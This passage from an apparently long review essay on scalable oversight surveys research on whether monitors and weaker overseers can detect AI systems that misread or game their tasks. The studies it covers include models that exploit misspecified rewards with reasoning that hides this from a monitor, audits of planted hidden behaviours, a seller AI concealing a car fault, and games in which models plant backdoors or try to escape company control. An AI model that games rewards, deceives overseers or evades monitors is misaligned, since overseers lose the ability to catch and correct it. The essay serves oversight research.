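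Both objections concern harms that people are guarding against. If nobody at the delivery company is watching for long waits, the routing system doesn't have to hide them, so a failure to notice them is no sign of deception. Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary misunderstandings than for attempts to seize power. But an overseer can also learn from what is missing from the system's reasoning, and to do this she only has to know what she wants. If she searches the reasoning behind 500 routes for any mention of waiting and finds none, she has good reason to suspect that the system isn't trying to shorten waits.

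In the same discussion, Leo Gao distinguished harm that an AI foresees but doesn't care about from harm it doesn't foresee. Getting the AI to report what it knows would help only with the harm it foresees. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction. Informed oversight could rule out misalignment as they define it, but not mistakes, which the system doesn't foresee. They recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, such as testing, staged release, automatic checks on an AI's actions and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

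### Reading the written reasoning

Suppose the routing system writes, "West first is 10 km and east first is 11 km, so west first." The dispatcher can see at once that it is comparing distances, not waiting times. She would see this even on a day when the shortest route also gives the shortest waits, so that checking the route could not reveal the misunderstanding. The route shows only which option the system chose, but the reasoning can also show how it compared the options. The dispatcher can therefore find the misunderstanding without any skill at routing and without a case in which the shortest route and the shortest waits differ.

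An overseer can find a misunderstanding in a system's written reasoning only if the text reflects what determines the output. Researchers call the reasoning "unfaithful" when it doesn't. The reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful, because the overseer only needs enough information to detect the behaviour that worries her. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well the reasoning lets a reader predict or detect what the system does. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) warns against taking all such reasoning at face value, but its experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

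In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt, in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when training rewards the wrong thing.

1. They wrote a true reward and a misspecified reward for each of three tasks. In a writing task with a word limit, the misspecified reward went to answers that exceeded the limit. In a judging task, the model scored two answers that people had liked equally, and the misspecified reward favoured answers by Google's Gemini over answers by Anthropic's Claude. In a programming task, the misspecified reward went to code that passed some of the tests but not all of them.
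2. They trained three models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, on each reward separately. Both rewards depended only on the output, so neither gave the models a direct reason to disguise their reasoning.
3. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the intended task, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output. It then judged whether the model was pursuing the intended task.

The monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited a misspecified reward. One of the scores Yan and Hewitt use combines hits and false alarms as

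$$h(1-f),$$

where *h* is the share of outputs it flags from models trained on the misspecified reward, and *f* is the share it flags from models trained on the true one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that never flags anything scores 0. The table averages the three models. Its last column gives scores after an attempt to make the reasoning more informative.

| Task | Outputs that exploited the misspecified reward | Monitor's score | Score after the attempted fix |
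|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

Flagging outputs by tossing a coin would score 0.25, but it would also flag half the outputs of correctly trained models. The monitor's main weakness was missing cases, so the absence of a flag was poor evidence that a model was doing the intended task.

In the writing task, the models reasoned mainly about staying within the word limit, then wrote up to three times that many words. An overseer checking their reasoning for a misunderstanding would have found a correct reading of the task. In the judging task, the models rarely discussed in their reasoning which company's model had written an answer. The monitor did better on programming when the reasoning included draft code that it could check, but in some training runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

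Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the more capable GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised the average score by only 0.12, and Luna detected no more cases in the judging task. This is fairly good news for weaker overseers, because a less capable monitor may do almost as well when the reasoning reveals the behaviour. A more capable monitor is little help when the reasoning doesn't reveal it.

The models that exceeded a stated word limit broke an explicit instruction, which is not a typical misunderstanding. Yan and Hewitt also trained models on the writing task without mentioning the limit, which is closer to a case where the overseer wants something she never wrote down. The average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. It fell from 0.30 to 0.14 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.31 to 0.05 for Nemotron, but rose from 0.34 to 0.51 for gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning of gpt-oss-120b listed more topics to cover, which the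 monitor treated as a sign of a long answer. So monitoring can fail even when the reward doesn't contradict the prompt, though three models on one task are too few to tell how often it will.

### Describing the reward in words

Yan and Hewitt's attempted fix didn't require them to know what was wrong with the reward. They gave a language model examples of outputs from training, with their rewards, and had it propose descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. Then they restarted training with the description in half of the prompts, and taught the model to reason the same way without it.

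After this, the monitor's hit rate rose from 18% to 85%, and reasoning about the programming task included lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the true reward, especially in the judging task. There, the generated description of the true reward included aiming for a tie "regardless of response quality", which the monitor treated as suspicious.

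A description of what training rewarded may help a weaker overseer more than the model's reasoning does. One such description read, "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit." The overseer could compare this sentence with what she intended without reading any of the model's reasoning. But producing such a description requires a record of the training outputs and their rewards, which an overseer outside the company that trained the model may not have.

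Developers can also accidentally reward or penalise a system's reasoning during training, which means the reasoning is no longer an independent check for misunderstandings. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes.

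Some of a system's reasons for acting may never appear in its written reasoning. Shah and colleagues point out that a system may act on statistical patterns in a large amount of data, or on learned concepts that have no short description in words. An overseer would have to examine the system's internal states to find these reasons.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. People judge whether the forecast video looks good, and the AI chooses its actions accordingly. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some produce a good video by keeping the diamond safe, and others by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera.

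To forecast the video correctly after tampering, the predictor must in some sense have accounted for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting it to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". Extra cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. The researchers would prefer to train a "reporter", an addition to the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

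People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would get all of these right. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

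| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the video shows it | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a convincing fake image | "No" | "Yes" |

Training includes only cases like the first two, so it can't distinguish between the reporters. If people also mislabel a few cases, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues' example of the engineer has the same ambiguity.

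A human simulator has learned to answer "What would a person say?" instead of the question people meant to ask. It has misunderstood its task rather than lied in the ordinary sense, so an overseer who uses it to look for misunderstandings is relying on a tool with the same kind of problem.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. So their example shows that the simple method might produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. Burns and colleagues found that student models often corrected their teachers' mistakes, which is some reason for optimism.

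Even an honest reporter would solve only part of the dispatcher's problem, because Christiano and colleagues want it to answer questions about facts in the world, not about what the AI is trying to do. It could tell her the mean wait for the westward route if the system represents that figure and she thinks to ask.

### Can two mechanisms be told apart?

The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind this work, has also considered a method that doesn't depend on asking the right question. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* starts from the idea that a forecast can look good for different reasons. The video normally shows a diamond because one is there, but after tampering it shows one because somebody designed the image to be convincing. If these two mechanisms leave different traces inside the predictor, an overseer could flag any forecast produced in an unusual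 way, even without knowing what was wrong with it.

Nobody knows whether an efficient test for such differences always exists. The article illustrates the difficulty with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, we pick a random smaller number *a* and check whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

which means that *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when we divide them by *n*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

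The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. That coincidence makes 561 pass Fermat's test. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors except 1, which is a different reason, but the test gives the same result for both.

A better test can separate them. Dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing its square, 2^280, by 561 leaves 1, so 67² must also leave a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 560 could have a square that leaves 1, so 561 isn't prime. Tests of this sort work quickly even on very large numbers, but mathematicians didn't have them until the 1970s.

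Like someone who has only Fermat's test, a predictor might forecast the video correctly without any efficient way to tell a real diamond from a convincing image. The Alignment Research Center article says that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" which it is. An honest reporter then couldn't tell the overseer whether the diamond was real. Studying the predictor's internals wouldn't help either, because there would be no efficient test to find. This resembles Wentworth's unthought thoughts, except that here even asking the right question would fail.

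The article's author knew of no clear example of two mechanisms that no known efficient method can distinguish, but saw only about a 20% chance of a general theorem strong enough to rule out hidden tampering. Without such a theorem, developers could try to make tampering harder than the real task, or check in advance that the AI understands the situation well enough to recognise tampering.

Work on this question has since slowed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one Alignment Research Center researcher's personal view, says that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". The Center now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour from its parameters instead of from sample outputs. It aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the model has never done so in a test. The method already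 beats sampling on average across simple networks with random parameters, but training gives a network structure that random parameters lack.

The Center hopes to identify this structure by watching it form during training. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that no efficient inspection would reveal more than its inputs and outputs. If the same can happen to a neural network, an overseer who receives only the finished model may not be able to find structure that they could have seen by watching its training.

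The plan also requires a mathematical definition of which outcomes are good. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the Center's work.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether inspection works by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and seeing whether an investigator finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The investigator is an AI agent that questions a model over several turns and then gives its best guess at the behaviour. The agent's tools range from ways of prompting the model to methods for examining the model's internals, so researchers can compare how much each tool helps.

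Agents succeeded most often with tools for questioning the model from outside, supported by software that organises the questioning. This is encouraging for overseers who can't interpret a network's internals. The benchmark also revealed a "tool-to-agent gap". An agent may fail to make good use of a tool even when the tool's output points to the right explanation, so better inspection tools don't automatically produce better audits.

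All 56 models have something to find, so tests on them can't measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary models. The experimenters also know the right answer because they planted it. If a misunderstanding arose naturally, the investigator might correctly report that the system ranks routes by distance, but an overseer who didn't know that waiting times mattered wouldn't recognize this as a mistake.

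Jordan Taylor, giving his own view rather than that of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks investigators can usually find a planted goal today if the model is aware of having it. He warns that oversight may get harder as models become more capable and take on tasks that people find harder to understand. A model that has misunderstood its task may be aware of its goal without being aware that the goal is wrong. It then has no reason to hide the goal, which should help investigators, but it also lacks any awareness of wrongdoing that they might notice.

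### What the overseer needs for each method

| Method | Access | Computing power | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | The reasoning, with nothing important removed | Little for one answer, more for thousands | Knowing the intended task and following the text |
| Describing the reward | Training outputs and their rewards | Modest for the description; a second training run to change the reasoning | Judging a short description, but running the method takes machine-learning skill |
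| Training a reporter | The model's internal states | Further training | Giving reliable answers to the training questions |
| Telling mechanisms apart | The parameters, and perhaps the training process | Unknown, since no general method exists | Research-level mathematics and machine learning |
| Auditing with an AI agent | Conversation with the model, or its internals for some tools | Many exchanges per model | Judging whether the reported behaviour is wanted |

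The overseer can hand much of the technical work to specialists or other AI systems, but a lack of access is harder to make up for. A customer who can only exchange messages with a model can question it and read whatever reasoning the company displays, but needs the company's cooperation to examine the model's internal states or training record.

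## How large a gap in ability have overseers bridged in experiments?

Scoring an overseer's verdicts requires knowing which ones were right, so researchers mostly use questions with known answers and deliberately create a gap in ability.

Some experiments create a gap by withholding information from the judge. The system reads an article, while the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers and any passages the system quotes. Other experiments have a smaller language model judge a larger one, which is cheaper than hiring people.

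In "sandwiching" experiments, non-specialists oversee a model whose ability lies between their own and that of specialists, and use its help to try to match the specialists' answers. Anthropic's 2022 experiment used a simpler version, with known answers in place of the specialists. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that people who could question a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They can't have just accepted whatever the model told them, because then they would only have matched its score.

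Each method creates a different kind of gap. One well-chosen quotation can be enough for a judge who hasn't read the article, but it won't help a judge who can't follow the mathematics.

### Weak models as judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of helping a judge answer nine sets of questions. These included debate and "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge questions the adviser. In the main experiments, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 gave the advice, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

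When the researchers told the advisers which answer to defend, and made a lone adviser defend the wrong one half the time, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate had a less consistent advantage over judging without help. On questions about a hidden article, it made every judge more accurate except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they could read the article. On text questions where judge and advisers had the same information and differed only in ability, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did better alone. The evidence that debate helps is therefore stronger for judges who lack information than for those who lack only ability.

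Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. The adviser was right on 88% of the questions about articles. A judge with a single adviser found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Such a judge can still look accurate, because one who accepted every answer about the articles would be right 88% of the time while catching none of the mistakes. Judges caught far more of the wrong answers when an opponent argued against the adviser, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

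People can fail in a similar way. In consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, as Zhang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

Stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, and extra rounds of debate made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason in writing before deciding either had no clear effect or made its verdicts worse. Kenton and his co-authors suspect that after working through the problem alone, a weak judge disregards better reasoning from the stronger models.

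### A gap of 400 points

Elo ratings, which chess players use, allow researchers to put a number on a gap in ability. If an overseer has rating *G* in some game and the system has rating *S*, the overseer should win with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S-G)/400}}.$$

A player who is 400 points behind should win one game in eleven, or about 9%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how much general ability helps a language model as an overseer and as the overseer's opponent. It compares each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, with two ratings for every game studied, one for each role.

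| Game | Overseer's job | What more ability does for the overseer | What more ability does for the opponent | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find a hidden killer through discussion and votes | Helps a lot | Helps less | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps | Almost nothing | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model planted in a program | Helps a little | Helps a lot | 10.0% |
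| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company's control | Helps | Almost nothing | 9.4% |

The success rate stays below 52% in every game. Debate has by far the highest rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other three games, random play almost never wins, so a 10% success rate requires some skill.

The estimates already assume that overseers work in the best possible chain. The first overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to the target. A longer chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so each added step is another chance to fail.

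Suppose an overseer leads by 200 points in some game against a system of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. The system to be overseen is 500 points stronger in general ability. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps of 250, each overseer is 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 18% of the time. With three equal steps, each overseer is slightly ahead and wins 55% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 16% of the time. Two steps work best but still usually fail. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, but in a real chain an early mistake could make later ones more likely.

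An overseer's success rate can be low for reasons other than failing to notice a fault. To win at Backdoor Code, the opponent has to write a fault that passes the program's ordinary tests, produces a wrong output on a chosen input and escapes the overseer's attention. More capable opponents won more often because more of their faults met the first two conditions. Among the faults that did, those written by more capable opponents were no more likely to escape the overseer's attention.

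In these games, Engels and colleagues instructed models to deceive the overseer, escape or defend a false answer, whereas a system that has misunderstood its task has no reason to hide it. But the overseers knew what they were looking for, as a villager knows there is a killer, while a dispatcher may not suspect that anything is wrong with her routes.

### Checking with a second model

An overseer without an answer key can ask another model whether an answer looks right. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising a second model finds the first one's answer. The second model reads the question and the answer, and its calculations give a probability for each successive word or part of a word. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*_T, the surprise is

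$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}.$$

A one-word answer scores 1.25 if the checker gives it a probability of 80%, and 50 if the checker gives it 2%. The test takes little compute because the checker doesn't have to write anything.

The experiment tested this method with seven small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. When answers were scored by the first model's own uncertainty instead, the figure was only about 60%, because a model that is confidently wrong shows little uncertainty.

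The size of the ability gap made no clear difference on MMLU. The figure was 90% when Qwen 7B checked OLMo 7B, a model of the same size from another family, and 84% when it checked the much smaller Qwen 0.5B. A stronger checker helped on TriviaQA, which asks open general-knowledge questions. Pairs with a large gap averaged 78%, compared with 59% for pairs with a small gap. A checker that also lacks the relevant fact has no basis for treating a wrong answer as unlikely.

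Qwen 7B and OLMo 7B are the same size, but Qwen answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo only 56%, so Qwen, the checker in the most successful pairing, was still more accurate than the model it checked. Gorbett and Jana never used a checker less accurate than the model it checked. Their results suggest that a different kind of model can be as useful a checker as a stronger one, but they don't show how well a weaker one would do.

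Gorbett and Jana found that a checker can fail when its ability is close to that of the model it checks. On TriviaQA, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. With Qwen as the checker, wrong answers scored higher than right ones only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Using Mistral's own uncertainty as the score raised this to 85% on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to the checker sharing the other model's mistakes.

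Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each get 100 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they share about 10 of them, so they agree on about 820 questions and are wrong on 1.2% of those. If they share 80 mistakes, they agree on 960 questions and are wrong on 8.3% of those. An overseer who saw agreement rise from 82% to 96% would probably feel reassured, even though an agreed answer would be nearly seven times as likely to be wrong.

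Two models can misread an instruction in the same way as easily as they can share a factual error. If both take "best route" to mean the shortest, the checker will have no reason to flag the westward route. The dispatcher won't make this mistake, however little she knows about routing, because she knows what she meant.

### Leaving the logic to a solver

A model may identify all the relevant facts about an agent's work and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the job of judging the work between a language model and a solver, a program that checks whether given facts satisfy given rules.

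In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on an $800 budget and says that if the trip is by air, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that begins on 15 March.

1. The language model breaks the request down into small questions about the total price, the budget and the two dates.
2. It finds the answers in the record of what the agent did, or ordinary software reads them off where the record is structured.
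3. It writes the user's requirements as formal rules.
4. The solver checks the rules. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day before the flight arrives, so it rejects the booking.

The solver can't reason its way into accepting a bad booking, and the agent's justifications don't affect its result. But the example contains an error in translating the user's request into a formal rule. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the arrival day, while the rule only requires it to start no earlier than that. A hotel booked from 18 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a hotel for the first two nights.

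The table compares this method with simply asking a language model for a verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge in both cases, and the figures are averages over seven agents.

| What the judge had to notice | Language model alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 76.2% |
| Broken user requirements in orders and bookings | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Invented results | 65.4% | 93.7% |

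In a separate test, judges and agents came from the Qwen 2.5 family and ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Language models judging alone were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents' work, but only 62% to 71% about the largest agents'. With the solver, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, even when the smallest model judged the largest. That gap in size is one of the widest that any of these overseers bridged.

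Half of the runs in that test were deceptive, far more than an overseer would normally see. If the judge's 93% accuracy meant that it caught 93% of deceptive runs and wrongly flagged 7% of the others, and only 2% of runs were deceptive, about 21% of its flags would be correct.

Another reason for caution is that Zhou and colleagues decided which verdicts were correct by a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If these models all misread a user's request in the same way, a judge who read it correctly would score lower. The remaining errors came mainly from the language model's part of the work, including breaking what the user wanted down into rules.

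### Naming the error

An overseer can reject a bad answer for a bad reason. Most experiments count this as a success, but she can't tell the system what to fix, and she may miss the next error of the same kind. Recchia and colleagues collected long solutions and arguments in which experts had marked the errors. They asked models to judge whether the reasoning was sound and, if it wasn't, to identify the error. The table shows the best result on each task, which didn't always come from the same model. The first score, F1, combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

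| Material | Judging it right or wrong (F1) | Naming the error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Difficult science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematical theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | – | 40% |

GPT-4o judged the science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 did but was worse at naming their errors, so skill at one task didn't guarantee skill at the other.

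The last row is the most relevant to misunderstandings, because a system that minimises distance will sometimes choose the right route for the wrong reason. Human experts found such faults even harder to name, succeeding 26% of the time. The scoring may explain part of the difficulty, since skilled programmers often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument, and another language model judged whether two descriptions of an error matched.

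A model that can name errors can write critiques to help a human reviewer. Recchia and colleagues call earlier results with critiques promising, but note that they came from fairly simple tasks, such as summarising a text by topic. Critiques can also make reviewers too suspicious. Reviewers may then find more errors only because they reject more answers, right or wrong, as Han and colleagues' judges did with longer reviews. Studies of critiques therefore have to count false alarms too.

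In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), an AI model sold a used car with a failing transmission, under orders not to mention the fault. The overseer was the buyer, also an AI model. A monitor with about 2 billion parameters assisted the buyer by reading the seller's private reasoning and warning of any concealment it found. The researchers checked 60 warnings by hand and found that 50 were right and 10 were false alarms. They didn't measure how much concealment the monitor missed.

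When a buyer with 27 billion parameters faced a seller with 235 billion, the warnings raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from about 8% to 41%. Even with the warnings, a buyer with 2 billion parameters bought the car from that seller more often than not, which suggests that a correct warning is of limited use to an overseer who doesn't know how to act on it.

### Falling back on a safe default

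An overseer who can't judge every action well can still limit the harm by choosing something safe when in doubt. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, turn this into a rule that adjusts its own caution. Several weaker overseers score each action the agent is considering and also score a safe default, such as doing nothing. Write *U* for how much the agent favours an action, and Δ for the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for the default. The method picks the action with the highest value of

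$$U - \lambda\Delta.$$

The number *λ* sets how much weight the overseers' concerns carry. After each step the method replaces it with

$$\lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha),$$

where *ℓ* is the harm that the step turned out to cause, *α* is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate, and *η* sets how fast the method reacts. If *α* and *η* are both 0.1, a step with a harm of 1 raises *λ* by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel out one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below about 10%. The method belongs to a family of statistical techniques called conformal, which adjust a threshold to meet a chosen error rate without assumptions about how the cases arise.

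The researchers tested the method on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. In one game, oversight with a target of 10% reduced the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5% to 10.9%. The average reward fell from 54 to 49, compared with 35 for always choosing the safest action. In a separate experiment, the method also kept violations close to the target when the stronger model was told to sabotage its own code.

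Meeting the target is weak evidence that the overseers detected anything. If their scores were uninformative, *λ* would keep rising until the agent fell back on the default often enough to meet the target rate of harm. The agent would then do less useful work than it would with better overseers.

The method also depends on finding out afterwards whether a step did harm. In the games, separate runs of Sonnet supplied this information, so the weaker overseers relied on the same model they were overseeing. A dispatcher who never measures waiting times would record no harm from the westward route, and the method would lower *λ* instead of raising it. Overman and Bayati mention a related approach that passes a case to a stronger judge when a weaker one lacks confidence. This helps only if the stronger judge knows what the overseer wants.

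### Wrong answers and wrong tasks

Most of these experiments test whether an overseer notices a wrong answer to a question that everybody reads the same way. The adventure games come closer to testing for a wrong task, because the overseers watch for harm while the player pursues a reward that doesn't account for it. The task there is misspecified, though, rather than misunderstood. The orders and bookings that Zhou and colleagues used come closer still, since the judge has to notice when an agent has ignored what the user asked for or implied. The solver helped least there, adding less than 9 points, compared with 28 for invented results. Some of the agents may also have understood the request and simply made mistakes. Yan and Hewitt's experiment was a more direct test, and their monitor missed most of the outputs that exploited the wrong reward.

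Experiments on wrong answers may make a misunderstanding look easier to detect than it is. A judge who chooses between two answers knows that one is wrong and can see the alternative. A dispatcher usually gets one route and no hint that "best" has a second meaning. If she set up a debate between two systems that both minimise distance, they would argue about which route was shorter and might never mention waiting times.

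The same experiments may also make detection look harder than it is. In most of them the system has all the judge's information and is more capable, whereas the dispatcher knows what she wants and the system may not. A gap of 400 points leaves a debate judge close to guessing because the judge can't work out the answer. But the dispatcher can add up waiting times no matter how good the system is at routing.

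It is therefore unclear how much a system's general ability matters once the overseer knows the intended task. There is limited evidence from the orders and bookings, where Claude Opus 4.5, working with the solver, judged four Qwen agents. It correctly judged 71.0% of the runs by the agent with 7 billion parameters, 74.5% for 14 billion, 78.5% for 32 billion and 64.2% for 72 billion. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as agent size increased, but four agents are too few to establish a trend, and the judge was more capable than any of them.
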